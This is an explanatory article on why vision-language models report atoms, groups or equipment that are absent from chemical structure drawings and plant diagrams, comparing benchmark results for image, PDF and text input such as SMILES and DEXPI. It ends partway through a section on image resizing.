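# Why vision-language models invent structures when reading chemical diagrams, and how text input compares

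## Chemical diagrams, their text equivalents, and how a model receives each

Chemists and chemical engineers record much of their knowledge in drawings of molecular structures, reactions and plant layouts. A computer can search this content or calculate with it only after someone converts it into text or a data file. Vision-language models, which accept both images and text and answer in text, can now attempt the conversion from the picture alone. They sometimes report atoms, groups or equipment that the drawing does not contain, and the result can still look like sound chemistry.

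In *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 300 drawings of molecules and asked for a three-dimensional structure of each. One drawing, of a rhodium complex, has a methyl group (CH3) beside a crowded label for a trifluoromethyl group (CF3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote a trifluoromethyl group in both places, so its molecule had three fluorine atoms too many and three hydrogens too few. The error can't be detected from the answer alone, because a ring can carry three trifluoromethyl groups as well as two. Seven of the nine models built this molecule correctly.

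How often this happens depends on the model and the drawings. The set of atoms was right in 74.0% of the structures GPT-6 Sol returned, 97.0% of those from GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, and 54.5% of those from GPT-6 Luna, the weakest. Some of the errors may come from building the structure rather than reading the drawing, because the models had to write out every hydrogen and the prompt was ambiguous about this. Lin and Fan (2026), in *LVRE*, tested reading alone, on drawings from journal articles, and required every atom, bond and charge to match the reference. In a single pass, GPT-5.6 Sol got 44.0% right, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 36.0%. This standard is harsh but chemically fair, because missing one stroke turns a double bond into a single bond and gives a different compound.

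### Molecules and molecule families

The usual drawing of the painkiller paracetamol has a hexagon with double lines on alternate sides. A line runs from one corner to the letters OH, and another runs from the opposite corner to NH. From NH, a line continues to an unlabelled corner, which has a double line to an O and a single line that ends without a label. That unlabelled end is a carbon atom with three hydrogens, and every unlabelled corner is also a carbon. Only five of the molecule's 20 atoms appear as letters, so the reader has to infer the other fifteen.

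SMILES, a line notation that David Weininger published in 1988, writes the same molecule as `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`. From left to right:

| Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `C` | the carbon at the loose end; its three hydrogens go unwritten |
| `C` | the next carbon, on a single bond, which needs no symbol |
| `(=O)` | a branch: an oxygen on a double bond; after the closing bracket the string returns to the carbon before it |
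| `N` | the nitrogen, with one unwritten hydrogen |
| `c1` | the first ring carbon; lower case marks an aromatic atom, and the 1 opens a ring |
| `cc` | two more ring carbons |
| `c(O)` | the ring carbon opposite the nitrogen, with the OH group as a branch |
| `c` | the fifth ring carbon |
| `c1` | the sixth; the second 1 closes the ring back to the first |

Moving one `c` in paracetamol's string, `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`, from after the `(O)` to before it gives `CC(=O)Nc1cccc(O)c1`. This is metacetamol, a compound with the same formula but the OH group on the adjacent ring carbon. The new string is valid, meaning that it follows the notation's rules and the atoms' bonding limits, so only checking for an exact match with the correct structure would reveal the error.

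Converting a drawn molecule into a machine-readable structure is called optical chemical structure recognition (OCSR). Specialised programs did this before general vision-language models attempted it. *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph* (Andonian, Rodriques and colleagues, 2026) sorts these programs into two families. Some, such as DECIMER, generate a SMILES string directly from the image. Others, such as MolScribe, first predict where the atoms are and which bonds join them, then a chemistry toolkit assembles the molecule.

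Some drawings have no SMILES equivalent. The notation suits organic molecules but handles bonds to metals poorly, as it does figures in which a circle stands for a whole group. For *MolRecBench-Wild*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,000 structure drawings, including hard cases, from 820 chemistry papers and had to devise their own notation to record them. According to Lin and Fan, only 2,392 of the 5,024 drawings in the August 2026 release qualify for scoring as SMILES.

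Patents add a further complication, because they usually claim many molecules at once. A Markush structure does this with a fixed scaffold and variable positions labelled R1, R2 and so on, often with text alongside that lists what each label may be. Take paracetamol, replace everything from the nitrogen outwards with R1, and the drawing covers as many compounds as the text allows. CXSMILES, an extension of SMILES from the software company ChemAxon, can record the result:

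`Oc1ccc([*])cc1 |$;;;;;R1;;$|`

The part before the first bar is ordinary SMILES, with `[*]` as a placeholder. The list between the bars has one slot per atom, numbered from zero. Only slot 5 is filled, and it gives the placeholder's name. Other fields hold information that a single molecule never needs. In an example from Andonian and colleagues, `m:6:1.2.3.4.5` means that atom 6 may bond to any one of atoms 1 to 5, and `Sg:n:7:r:ht` marks atom 7 as a unit that repeats r times. All these fields identify atoms by number, so a model that writes the atoms in a new order without renumbering the fields puts the label on the wrong atom, though the string may still be readable.

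### Reaction schemes and plant diagrams

A reaction scheme sets several molecules in a row, with starting materials before an arrow and products after it. Reagents, solvents and temperatures usually sit above or below the arrow, so a compound's place on the page tells the reader what it does. In reaction SMILES a pair of `>` signs replaces the arrow and full stops separate the molecules. The standard preparation of paracetamol from 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride, with acetic acid as the by-product, becomes:

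`Nc1ccc(O)cc1.CC(=O)OC(C)=O>>CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1.CC(=O)O`

Reagents can go between the two `>` signs. The string has no field for temperatures, times or yields, so whoever extracts a scheme has to record them separately.

A piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) uses symbols for tanks, pumps, valves and instruments, and lines for pipes and signals. The main items carry tags such as P-101. In *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams*, Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026) distinguish a P&ID's topology, which is what connects to what, from its specification data, such as materials and pressure ratings. They note that most industrial P&IDs still exist as PDFs or on paper.

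The machine-readable counterpart is a DEXPI file. DEXPI stands for Data Exchange in the Process Industry, an association whose members include BASF, Equinor and Shell. Its standard, as *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) sets out, combines an information model that belongs to no one vendor with an XML file format, and version 2.0.1 also covers the simpler block flow and process flow diagrams. AVEVA, a maker of plant-design software, documents an XML schema for such files. Cut down to the essentials, a pump and the pipe that leaves it take two lines in that style:

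```
<Equipment ID="E1" TagName="P-101" ComponentClass="CentrifugalPump"><Nozzle ID="N1"/></Equipment>
<PipingNetworkSegment ID="S1"><Connection FromID="N1" ToID="N2"/></PipingNetworkSegment>
```

The first line records a centrifugal pump with the tag P-101 and one nozzle, the stub where a pipe attaches. The second records a length of pipe from that nozzle to N2, a nozzle on another item, such as a tank. A long pipe needs several of these entries because, under AVEVA's rules, a segment ends at every junction in the flow and every change of specification. To learn where a pipe goes on the drawing, the reader has to follow the line across the sheet, past crossings and labels. The file records the same connection as a pair of matching identifiers, which makes it easier to read correctly. The file still may not match the plant, however. *ChemE-as-Code* points out that a valid DEXPI file may no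 longer agree with the equipment list or the safety study.

### What the model receives

The two forms in each pair contain much the same chemistry, but a model does not treat them alike. In their review *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) point out that the same observation can take the form of a string, a vector or an image, and that models have given different outputs for these chemically equivalent forms.

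Plain text takes the fewest steps to reach the model. Software splits the string into tokens, which are short runs of characters, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Tokens may not line up with individual atoms; one may contain `CC` and the next `(=`. Still, splitting the string doesn't drop or change any characters.

An image consists only of pixels, even where it shows text. A neural network called a vision encoder converts regions of the image into vectors called visual tokens, which enter the language model together with the tokens of the user's question. MarkushGlyph, the Markush reader built by Andonian and colleagues, works this way. One network takes the cropped drawing and a short prompt and writes out the structure token by token. No separate step recognises the lettering, so the model receives the label R1 as part of the image, as it does the bonds.

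Makers of commercial models publish less about theirs. *Multimodal LLMs are blind* (Modern Descartes, 2025), written by a developer who was converting chemistry exams from PDF, estimates that the models split images into tiles of roughly 512 to 768 pixels a side and, judging by the prices, use something like 256 tokens for each. Those figures describe models of August 2025 and will not fit every product now, but they suggest that a few hundred vectors may represent an entire drawing. If the software shrinks the image first, fine strokes can disappear before the image reaches the encoder.

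The same post objects that the model cannot view the picture again after reading the question. This is no longer true of models with tools. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the models could crop and enlarge the drawing as they worked, but this did not guarantee an answer. Claude Opus 5 used all 100 of its allowed calls on one cobalt complex, with 46 image views and about 48 crops, and never wrote a structure.

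What a model receives from a PDF depends on the product. Many PDFs have a text layer, the characters that a reader can select and copy. The software may extract that layer as text, render each page as an image, or do both. The choice often matters little for a page of prose, but it matters a great deal for a structure drawing. If a page shows the structure of paracetamol, the text layer contains at most the drawing's letters (OH, NH and O), without the bonds. If the author pasted the structure in as a picture, the text layer contains nothing from the drawing. A scanned patent has no text layer unless someone has run character recognition on it. A model that receives only extracted text can still produce a well-formed structure from a compound's name in the caption or surrounding prose, but that structure isn't based on the drawing.

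Users cannot always tell which of these happened. Modern Descartes suspected that Gemini 2.5 Pro was also receiving some extracted text, because the model transcribed dense tables of six-digit numbers that visual tokens seemed too coarse to encode. Google had not confirmed this. When asked to mark the structure of sucrose on a page, the same model drew a box around the word "Sucrose" in the caption.

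Text is also not always the more compact option. A DEXPI file is made for design software and can store the drawing's geometry as well as its content. Alimin and Schweidtmann cite an earlier study in which one simple P&ID page took more than 150,000 tokens. They therefore convert the file into a graph and give the model short statements that omit the geometry, such as `(Pump1)-[:CONNECTED_TO]->(Valve2)`.

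### Fabrication, misreading and omission

Fabrication is output that has no counterpart in the diagram. Xu and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, while building a molybdenum complex, wrote the oxygen of one ligand twice and detected the duplicate only when it viewed a picture of its own structure. The reference P&ID that the DEXPI group uses to test software shows one large tank, two pumps, two heat exchangers and four instruments, according to *LLM-based Control Code Generation using Image Recognition* (2023). An equipment list for this drawing that included a third pump would contain a fabrication.

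In a misreading, the item is in the diagram, but the output gives it the wrong identity or value. Yang and colleagues show DECIMER reading the label Ph (a phenyl ring) as Pb (lead). General models make larger errors of the same kind. Modern Descartes' *Startup update 20* (2025) describes a language model that mistook a drawing of glucose in its five-membered ring form for fructose. On the reference P&ID, reporting the tag T4750 as T4150 would be a misreading.

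An omission is diagram content that is missing from the output. The commercial tool Mathpix, for example, dropped the phosphorus atoms from one of the molecules that Yang and colleagues examined. A reading of the reference P&ID that listed only three instruments would also contain an omission. Omissions are easy to overlook because checking each item in the output against the drawing catches only fabrications and misreadings. To find omissions, a reader has to check each item in the drawing against the output.

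Some errors fit more than one class, depending on the unit of counting. When GPT-6 Sol read a methyl in the rhodium complex as a trifluoromethyl, it made one misreading if we count groups, but fabricated three fluorines and omitted three hydrogens if we count atoms. Plant diagrams raise the same difficulty. In *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026) count missing and extra items, missing and extra connections, and connections of the wrong type. These counts correspond well to omission, fabrication and misreading, except that items are identified by their tags, so a tag with one wrong digit would count as one missing item and one extra item. Counting each piece the draughtsman drew (a label, bond, symbol or tag) as one unit stays closest to what a person checking the drawing would see.

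Many papers call all of these "hallucination". Alimin and Schweidtmann apply the word to any fluent answer that is factually wrong. Other papers use it more narrowly. *Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding* (2026), which does not deal with images, uses it for naming a functional group that the molecule lacks. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026), which covers text tasks, lists hallucination as one error type alongside missing substituents, wrong scaffolds, stereochemistry errors and faulty syntax. Readers cannot compare hallucination rates across these papers without checking what each one counted.

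## Choosing between image, PDF and text as the input

In tests that compare image and text input, a model answers questions about a diagram, once from an image and once from a text version, and researchers count the correct answers. The difference between the two scores shows which form to send only if nothing else changed between the runs. These tests also rarely sort errors into fabrications, misreadings and omissions.

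### What a fair comparison needs

The image and text runs need the same questions, since a higher score on text may only mean that the text questions were easier. They also need the same information. If the image includes a caption with the compound's name and the text version is only a SMILES string, the model in the image run can use the name instead of the drawing to answer. The answer format should also match, because guessing gets 25% right with four options but almost nothing when the model has to write out a structure.

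*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) built around these conditions. Its chemistry part has 800 questions with four options each. The team took SMILES strings from existing datasets and drew each molecule as a 400 by 400 pixel image with RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit. A model can answer every question from either the string or the drawing alone. When the options describe a compound, the wrong ones closely resemble the right one, which keeps the questions hard enough to reveal a gap between the two inputs.

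### The same questions with drawings and with SMILES

SEAM appeared in August 2025 and covers 21 models. The table gives the percentage of chemistry questions that seven of them answered correctly.

| Model | SMILES | Drawing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5 | 91.0 | 75.8 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.1 | 70.4 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.6 | 81.3 | 68.8 |
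| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 57.3 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.5 | 55.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.6 | 44.3 | 41.0 |

Of the 21 models, 19 did better with text. The two exceptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B, are small open models that scored close to the guessing rate on SMILES. Tang and colleagues' own scores don't support their claim that, in chemistry, models often do about as well or slightly better with images.

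Among the ten commercial models, the gap between SMILES and drawings ranged from 2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 21 for GPT-5-nano. It was no smaller in newer models. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o more with SMILES than with drawings, so its gap was twice as wide. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on drawings than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so users can't assume that a newer model will read drawings better.

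These drawings were also easy to read, since each showed one molecule in a standard computer rendering. Changing the resolution, removing the colour or turning the image upside down changed the benchmark's scores by at most about 3 points. Figures from journals are much harder. Even the best model in Lin and Fan's single-pass test made an error in more than half of them, so using images may well lower accuracy more on real documents than it did in SEAM.

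*ChemVTS-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the test that people are more likely to see quoted, but its headline figures are easy to misread because the image and text versions differ in more than how they present the structures. It uses 445 questions with pictures from high-school chemistry exams in China. In the image version, the model gets the whole question, including the wording, as a picture. In the text version, it gets the wording as text and the structures as SMILES strings. GPT-5 scored 66.29% on images and 81.05% on text, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.73% and 85.26%.

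The image average covers all 445 questions, but the text average covers only the 95 whose structures SMILES could express. The topic percentages that Huang and colleagues give imply that structural chemistry makes up 342 of the image questions (77%) but only 39 of the text questions (41%). Structural chemistry, which includes crystal lattices, was the hardest topic overall, so some of the apparent advantage of text comes from leaving out hard questions.

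Organic chemistry allows a much closer comparison. It has 50 image questions, and 49 of them also have a text version. Converted back into numbers of right answers, the results are:

| Model | Image (of 50) | Text (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42 | 39 |
| Doubao 1.6 Vision (ByteDance) | 44 | 39 |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 36 | 33 |
| InternVL 3 | 25 | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 21 | 27 |

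Only GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 did better with text. With so few questions, a difference of three or four could be chance, but these results don't show the ten-point advantage that the averages suggest for Gemini.

Huang and colleagues also report consistency, the share of questions that a model gets right in both forms or wrong in both. On the 95 questions that have both an image and a text version, consistency was 72.63% for GPT-5 and 90.53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Switching between image and text changed the result on 26 questions for GPT-5 and nine for Gemini, so the choice of form clearly matters more for GPT-5. Judging by the organic questions, at least two of Gemini's nine changes favoured the image, so text can have led by at most five questions out of 95, about half the gap between the two averages.

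A third version keeps the wording as text and supplies the structures as separate images, as when a user types a question and attaches a cropped drawing. This did not consistently improve scores. GPT-5 averaged 57.67% and Gemini 74.85%, both lower than with the whole question as a picture, while Llama 3.2 rose from 33.71% to 47.24%. These averages cover a different set of questions, 163 by the same calculation, but the share of structural chemistry is almost the same as in the image set.

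The grading also has weaknesses. A program based on Doubao, one of the six models being tested, marked the answers right or wrong. A second program sorted the wrong answers by cause, and visual recognition errors were the most common when models worked from images. It identified these errors partly by phrases such as "in the figure" next to "mistaken for". Its labels matched those of human checkers in all 30 cases they reviewed, but that is a small sample for a claim about causes.

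*MolSight* (2026), which describes a model for reading molecule images, notes that image input did significantly worse than SMILES on the bioactivity questions of the earlier MolVision benchmark. This agrees with SEAM but adds little detail.

### Comparisons that change more than the input

Several other studies change more than the form of the input, though people often cite them as evidence that models handle chemistry better as text.

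The earliest comparison is MaCBench, a benchmark from March 2025. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, all now old, and concluded that text beat pictures on every task that had both. Most of these tasks involved X-ray diffraction patterns, which are plots with peaks that identify a crystal, or tables of compositions. Asked for the position of the highest peak, the four models scored 100%, 85%, 80% and 30% from the plot, and all scored 100% from a list of numbers. This is unsurprising, since finding the largest number in a list is easier than measuring a plot.

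The benefit of text was less clear on the other tasks. When the models had to put the three strongest peaks in order, text raised GPT-4o's score from 17% to 44% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 46% to 39%. On composition tables, text raised every model's score, but the score from random guessing also rose from 29% to 63%, so the text questions must have been much easier to guess. Llama's 65% was hardly better than chance, and Claude's lead over guessing shrank from 38 points to 16.

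Only one of these tests used drawings of molecules. It had 20 questions about how two compounds are related, such as whether they are mirror images. The models got 15% to 30% right from drawings, compared with 14% for guessing. They still did only slightly better than chance when the question included SMILES strings, so their difficulty was not just in reading the drawings.

The Chemistry Olympiad study removed the image and put nothing in its place. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, collected 473 multiple-choice questions with images from the US competition, 204 from local exams and 269 from national ones. The images include charts, tables and apparatus as well as molecules. The team reran five models without the images and reports these changes for four of them, in percentage points:

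| Model | Local exams | National exams |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +2.4 | no gain reported |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −9.3 | −15.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | −33.3 | −40.9 |
| o4-mini | −35.8 | −41.3 |

The abstract highlights that removing the image sometimes improves accuracy. The only gain it quantifies is five questions out of 204, for a model that scored 30.9% with the images, not far above the guessing rate. The same model also improved slightly when Cui and colleagues removed the answer options, which suggests that the gain was noise rather than a sign that the images did harm. The stronger models depended heavily on the image, contrary to the abstract's warning. However, o4-mini got about half the local questions right without it, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the image.

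*MolLangBench* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests molecular structures given as images and as SMILES text, but with different models for each. It sets 18 kinds of recognition task, such as finding a functional group or all the atoms three bonds from a given one. The headline scores count an answer only if the model also locates the right atoms. On that measure, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70.0% from images. From SMILES, GPT-5 scored 86.2%, Claude Opus 4.1 69.2% and DeepSeek-R1 56.6%. The model using images outscored two of the three using text, which shows how much the results depend on the model.

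Cai and colleagues are right that vision did worse in their tests, and the gaps look far larger for editing a molecule or building one from a description. GPT-5 got 85.5% and 43.0% right on these tasks with SMILES, while the image run got 8.0% and 0%. But the image run used GPT Image 1, an image generator that had to draw its answers, and data extraction doesn't require drawing a molecule.

### Why part of the gap is a difference in task

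To answer a question about a drawing, a model has to identify the atoms and bonds and then reason about them. A SMILES string supplies the atoms and bonds, so the model only has to reason about them. A lower score with images on the same questions therefore doesn't show that the model reasons less well about molecules shown as pictures.

GPT-5's results in SEAM give an idea of how much recognition alone could explain. Suppose that after a correct reading the model answers as well as it does from SMILES, 91.0% of the time, and that after a misreading it guesses among the four options. If it reads 77% of the drawings correctly, its score comes to

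0.77 × 91.0% + 0.23 × 25% ≈ 75.8%,

which is exactly what it got. In practice some misreadings leave the answer unchanged. A model that misses a methyl group can still count the rings correctly, for example, so the true reading rate could be lower than 77%. Tang and colleagues did not measure reading separately. To do so, they would have had to ask each model to write out the structure first, then put the same question to it with its own transcription as text.

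*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (September 2026) tested models on conflicting evidence in ordinary prose, some of it supplied as text and some as an image of text. The models could transcribe the images almost perfectly, yet they still used the content differently from the same words supplied as text. It is unclear whether this carries over to structure drawings, because drawings are much harder to read than print and recognition errors may outweigh any other effect.

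Data extraction means recognizing the structure in a drawing, and someone who already had the SMILES string wouldn't need a model to do that. The text scores in these benchmarks show how well a model could use a perfectly extracted structure, but they don't indicate how accurate the extraction will be.

The matched chemistry tests also include no models newer than 2025. *TokenSwap* (2026), published in July, covers 42 models, including recent reasoning models, but it inserts everyday images into text questions and doesn't test chemical notation. It found that training on such mixed material can reduce the gap. There seems to be no matched comparison of drawings and SMILES for the leading models of late 2026. Recognition has improved, and GPT-6 Astra rarely got the atoms wrong in the tests by Xu and colleagues. A model that reads drawings that well has less to gain from text, at least on drawings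 of that kind.

### Where text input fails

A model that receives text can't misread a drawing, but it still has to rebuild the molecule from a line of characters. How well it does this depends on the notation. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, compared several notations, including one of their own called MolJSON. It lists the atoms, then the bonds between them. Methanol, with its hydrogens left out, looks like this:

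```
{"atoms": [{"id": "a1", "element": "C"}, {"id": "a2", "element": "O"}],
 "bonds": [{"source": "a1", "target": "a2", "order": 1}],
 "charges": null, "aromatic_n_h": null}
```

In one task, GPT-5 had to count the bonds on the shortest path between two halogen atoms in each of 2,919 molecules added to the PubChem database after the model's release. It got 98.5% right from MolJSON, 92.2% from SMILES and 82.7% from IUPAC names, which are systematic chemical names (paracetamol's is N-(4-hydroxyphenyl)acetamide). It also used fewer tokens with MolJSON, averaging 1,021 against 1,854 with SMILES. MolJSON probably did better because, with SMILES and names, the model has to work out which atoms are connected before it can trace the path. Names caused the most trouble when a molecule had fused rings, which share a bond.

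GPT-5 was much worse at writing structures than at reading them. The next table shows the share of 9,201 molecules that it converted from one notation to another without error.

| Given | Asked for SMILES | Asked for IUPAC name | Asked for MolJSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES | – | 43.5% | 92.3% |
| IUPAC name | 43.7% | – | 71.0% |
| MolJSON | 48.3% | 50.3% | – |

GPT-5 could read SMILES strings more reliably than it could write them. It nearly always listed the right atoms and bonds from a SMILES string, but it wrote a correct string in fewer than half of its attempts, even from a complete list of atoms and bonds. When it had to design a molecule that met a set of conditions, it succeeded 95.3% of the time when writing the answer in MolJSON and 64.0% of the time in SMILES.

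A model given an image can read the drawing correctly and then write the wrong SMILES string, which an exact-match score will count as a failure to read. Asking for a list of atoms and bonds, which a toolkit can turn into SMILES, should remove some of these errors. But Runcie and colleagues did not test images, and they left out stereochemistry, which MolJSON can't yet record. They also ran GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting and without tools, so it would probably score higher with more reasoning effort.

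MOL files, a common format for exchanging structures between chemistry programs, also list atoms and bonds, but as columns of numbers. In their tests, GPT-5-mini converted MOL files to MolJSON correctly 81.7% of the time, but to SMILES only 15.0% of the time. Simple reformatting would explain the MolJSON result, since the correct answers kept the file's numbering of the atoms. It is safer to convert a MOL file with a toolkit before giving the structure to a model.

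Even a correct SMILES string can cause different errors depending on how someone writes it. These four all stand for paracetamol:

| String | What differs |
|---|---|
| `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1` | the form used so far |
| `CC(=O)NC1=CC=C(O)C=C1` | explicit double bonds in the ring |
| `c1(O)ccc(NC(C)=O)cc1` | a different starting atom |
| `CC(=O)Nc8ccc(O)cc8` | a different ring number |

*MOLECULARIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes matter. Its 5,111 questions ask a model to count a molecule's features, identify the atoms involved, or write a molecule with given features. Software can check every answer exactly. The ten best models all did worse when the string departed from its canonical form, the single standard version that a toolkit generates for each molecule. A model that worked from the structure would have given the same answers, so part of these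 models' skill must lie in recognising familiar patterns of characters.

The overall scores were low as well. The best of 38 open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at its high reasoning setting, reached 47.5%, and no model specialised in chemistry scored above 8.7%. The top models gave answers of the right type 80% to 90% of the time, so formatting doesn't explain the low scores. For more than 1,000 questions, no model gave a correct answer. Bartmann and colleagues tested no commercial models, so these figures understate what the best systems could do at the time.

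One possible cause of errors with text input is that tokens don't line up with atoms. Tang and colleagues found that open models often split SMILES into pieces with no chemical meaning, such as `([`. But when they tried cleaner tokens on chess positions, which are also split into meaningless pieces, the score of Qwen2.5-VL-72B hardly changed (54.2% before, 54.0% after). They suggest that the model's lack of training on the new tokens cancelled out any benefit.

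A compound's common name is the least reliable text input. In the *ChemInsight* (2026) benchmark, models converted common names to the correct SMILES string only 29.4% to 56.6% of the time, and to the correct IUPAC name 44.5% to 78.8% of the time. A common name doesn't specify the compound's atoms or bonds, so the model has to recall the structure or guess it. If it guesses, it invents a structure even though there was no diagram to misread.

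### What is known about PDF input

No published test seems to have compared how a model reads a chemistry PDF with how it reads the same content as a cropped image or as text. The closest evidence is on prose and comes from *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), which tested seven models with the same text as characters and as images, including real pages from scientific PDFs and Wikipedia. The models often answered differently, and frequently worse, when given the image version. Extracted text is therefore the safer choice for the written parts of a paper, provided the extraction works.

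Cui and colleagues found automatic extraction from PDF exam papers unreliable because the layouts varied so much, so they transcribed the questions by hand and took screenshots of the figures. A multi-column article with structures between the paragraphs poses the same problem, and an extraction mistake can attach a compound number or a yield to the wrong structure before any model sees it.

If the software renders each page as an image, size becomes the main concern. During the MaCBench tests, the service for Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank any image whose longer side exceeded 1,568 pixels. An A4 page is 297 mm tall, so at that limit it has about 5 pixels per millimetre, and a structure 3 cm wide is about 160 pixels across. In SEAM, each drawing had its own image, 400 pixels on a side. Limits differ between products and have changed since, but a crop always gives the structure more of the allowed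 pixels than a full page does.

### Which form to send

Someone who already has the structure in machine-readable form should send it as text, because turning it into a picture adds a recognition step that can fail. For a molecule, the best choice is a canonical SMILES string or a list of atoms and bonds, generated by a toolkit from the original file. It is better to reduce a DEXPI file to a graph first, as Alimin and Schweidtmann do.

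Adding the drawing to the text is optional. In SEAM, it raised GPT-5's score by 2 points, made no difference to Claude Opus 4.1's and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 15. *MolEmb* (2026), which used a small model called Intern-S1-mini to predict molecular properties, found modest gains on most tasks from supplying both. It's worth testing the combination on a sample of a collection before using it on the whole.

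A chemical name should go through conversion software before it goes to a model. OPSIN, a program that Runcie and colleagues used to check their results, applies naming rules to convert systematic names into structures. Common names and trade names need a database lookup.

The first step with a PDF is to copy some text from the page. If it copies cleanly, the prose, tables and reaction conditions can go to the model as text. Structure drawings should go separately as high-resolution crops, each with its compound number. Uploading the whole file is convenient for finding the relevant pages, but the user can't tell what the model received.

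If only a picture exists, it is better to ask the model for the structure first, compare it with the drawing, and then ask further questions in a new request that gives the corrected structure as text. If the user asks directly for, say, the number of nitrogen atoms, any misreading is hard to notice because the number looks plausible. A transcription shows the user which atoms the model identified.

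Not every drawing can be converted to text. SMILES could not express the structures in 350 of the 445 questions in *ChemVTS-Bench*. In a large collection, the loss can be hard to notice. *ChemExplain* (October 2026), a benchmark of explanatory questions, keeps its structures as images but also tried a version that converted everything to SMILES first. That version discarded an entire reaction if a single molecule failed to convert. Dataset builders who convert drawings to text should keep the original images and count what the conversion leaves out, since the drawings that fail are likely to be the difficult ones.

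## Why models report parts that are not in the drawing

Errors can enter at any of several steps between uploading a drawing and getting an answer. Fine detail may be lost before the language model processes the image. The model may fail to work out which parts a line joins. It may fill in what it can't read clearly with something familiar, such as a common molecule or a usual plant layout. Its training may also have given it no reason to report that a part is unreadable. These explanations can all be true at once, but some have much better evidence than others, and most of the evidence comes from non-chemical diagrams.

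### From pixels to a string

Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, says that the service shrinks an image if it exceeds a Claude model's size limits, then divides it into patches of 28 by 28 pixels, each of which becomes one visual token. A drawing of paracetamol at 400 by 400 pixels, the size of the drawings in SEAM, doesn't need shrinking. Since 400 divided by 28 is a little over 14, the drawing takes 15 rows of 15 patches, or 225 visual tokens. OpenAI's guide to image input gives a patch size of 32 by 32 pixels for its recent models, so the same drawing takes 169.

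The patches don't line up with the atoms and bonds in the drawing. A bond 60 pixels long runs through two or more patches, the letters OH can fall across a boundary, and many patches contain only white background. The vision encoder therefore passes information between patches, layer by layer, so that the vector for the patch around the nitrogen can also reflect the bonds that lead to it.

The language model receives these vectors with the prompt and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, based on the image, the prompt and the answer so far. If it has written `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(` and the OH label is smudged, it might give oxygen a probability of 50%, fluorine 30% and chlorine 15%. The string has to continue, so the software picks one of them, and the finished SMILES doesn't show how probable that choice was.

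An error early in the output string can also lead to others. During training, a specialised recognition program always continues from a correct string. In use, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes, which it was not trained to do. *COMO* (Lyu and Ke, 2026), which presents one such program, calls this exposure bias.

Lyu and Ke show several drawings that a conventionally trained version of their program misread when it took the most probable token at each step. When they added some randomness and generated 32 answers per drawing, the answers included the correct structure. The program had probably extracted enough from these images to get the structure right but still produced the wrong string. A few chosen examples can't show how common this is, and general models may differ.

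With a SMILES prompt, the model never has to decide whether a mark is an oxygen or a fluorine.

### How small errors add up

A drawing of a medium-sized drug molecule might have 25 atoms, leaving out hydrogens, and 27 bonds. That makes 52 items to read. If the model reads each one correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole structure is right is

0.99^52 ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

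With 99.9% accuracy per item, it is

0.999^52 ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

So a reader that gets 99% of items right still gets about four in ten such molecules wrong. At that accuracy, it would read paracetamol, which has only 22 items, correctly 80% of the time. It would read a plant diagram with 200 symbols, tags and pipes without error only 13% of the time.

On the drawings that Yang and colleagues collected from chemistry papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30.06% of the SMILES strings right. If those molecules averaged 52 items, the model would need an accuracy of about 97.7% per item to reach this score, or roughly one error per drawing. A model can therefore have a low exact-match score even when nearly all of its output is correct, which is one reason invented parts are hard to spot.

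Real errors are not independent, because a smudge can affect several neighbouring atoms and one misread ring changes several bonds. When errors cluster like this, the same number of them affects fewer drawings, so more than 59% of the structures would be right.

### Detail lost before the language model starts

Modern Descartes compares image input to a caption of about 250 words, where the language model receives nothing that the caption leaves out. If lost detail causes invented parts, they should appear mostly where the drawing has small labels or thin lines. Enlarging those areas should help, but extra reasoning about the same image should not.

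The providers' resizing rules show how much detail an image can lose. Alimin and Schweidtmann tested models on an image of the DEXPI reference P&ID that measured 5,485 by 3,186 pixels. At its resolution of 330 dots per inch, a label 30 pixels high would be about 2.3 mm tall on paper. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the service resizes an image to the largest size that keeps its proportions and satisfies limits on the longer side and the number of patches.

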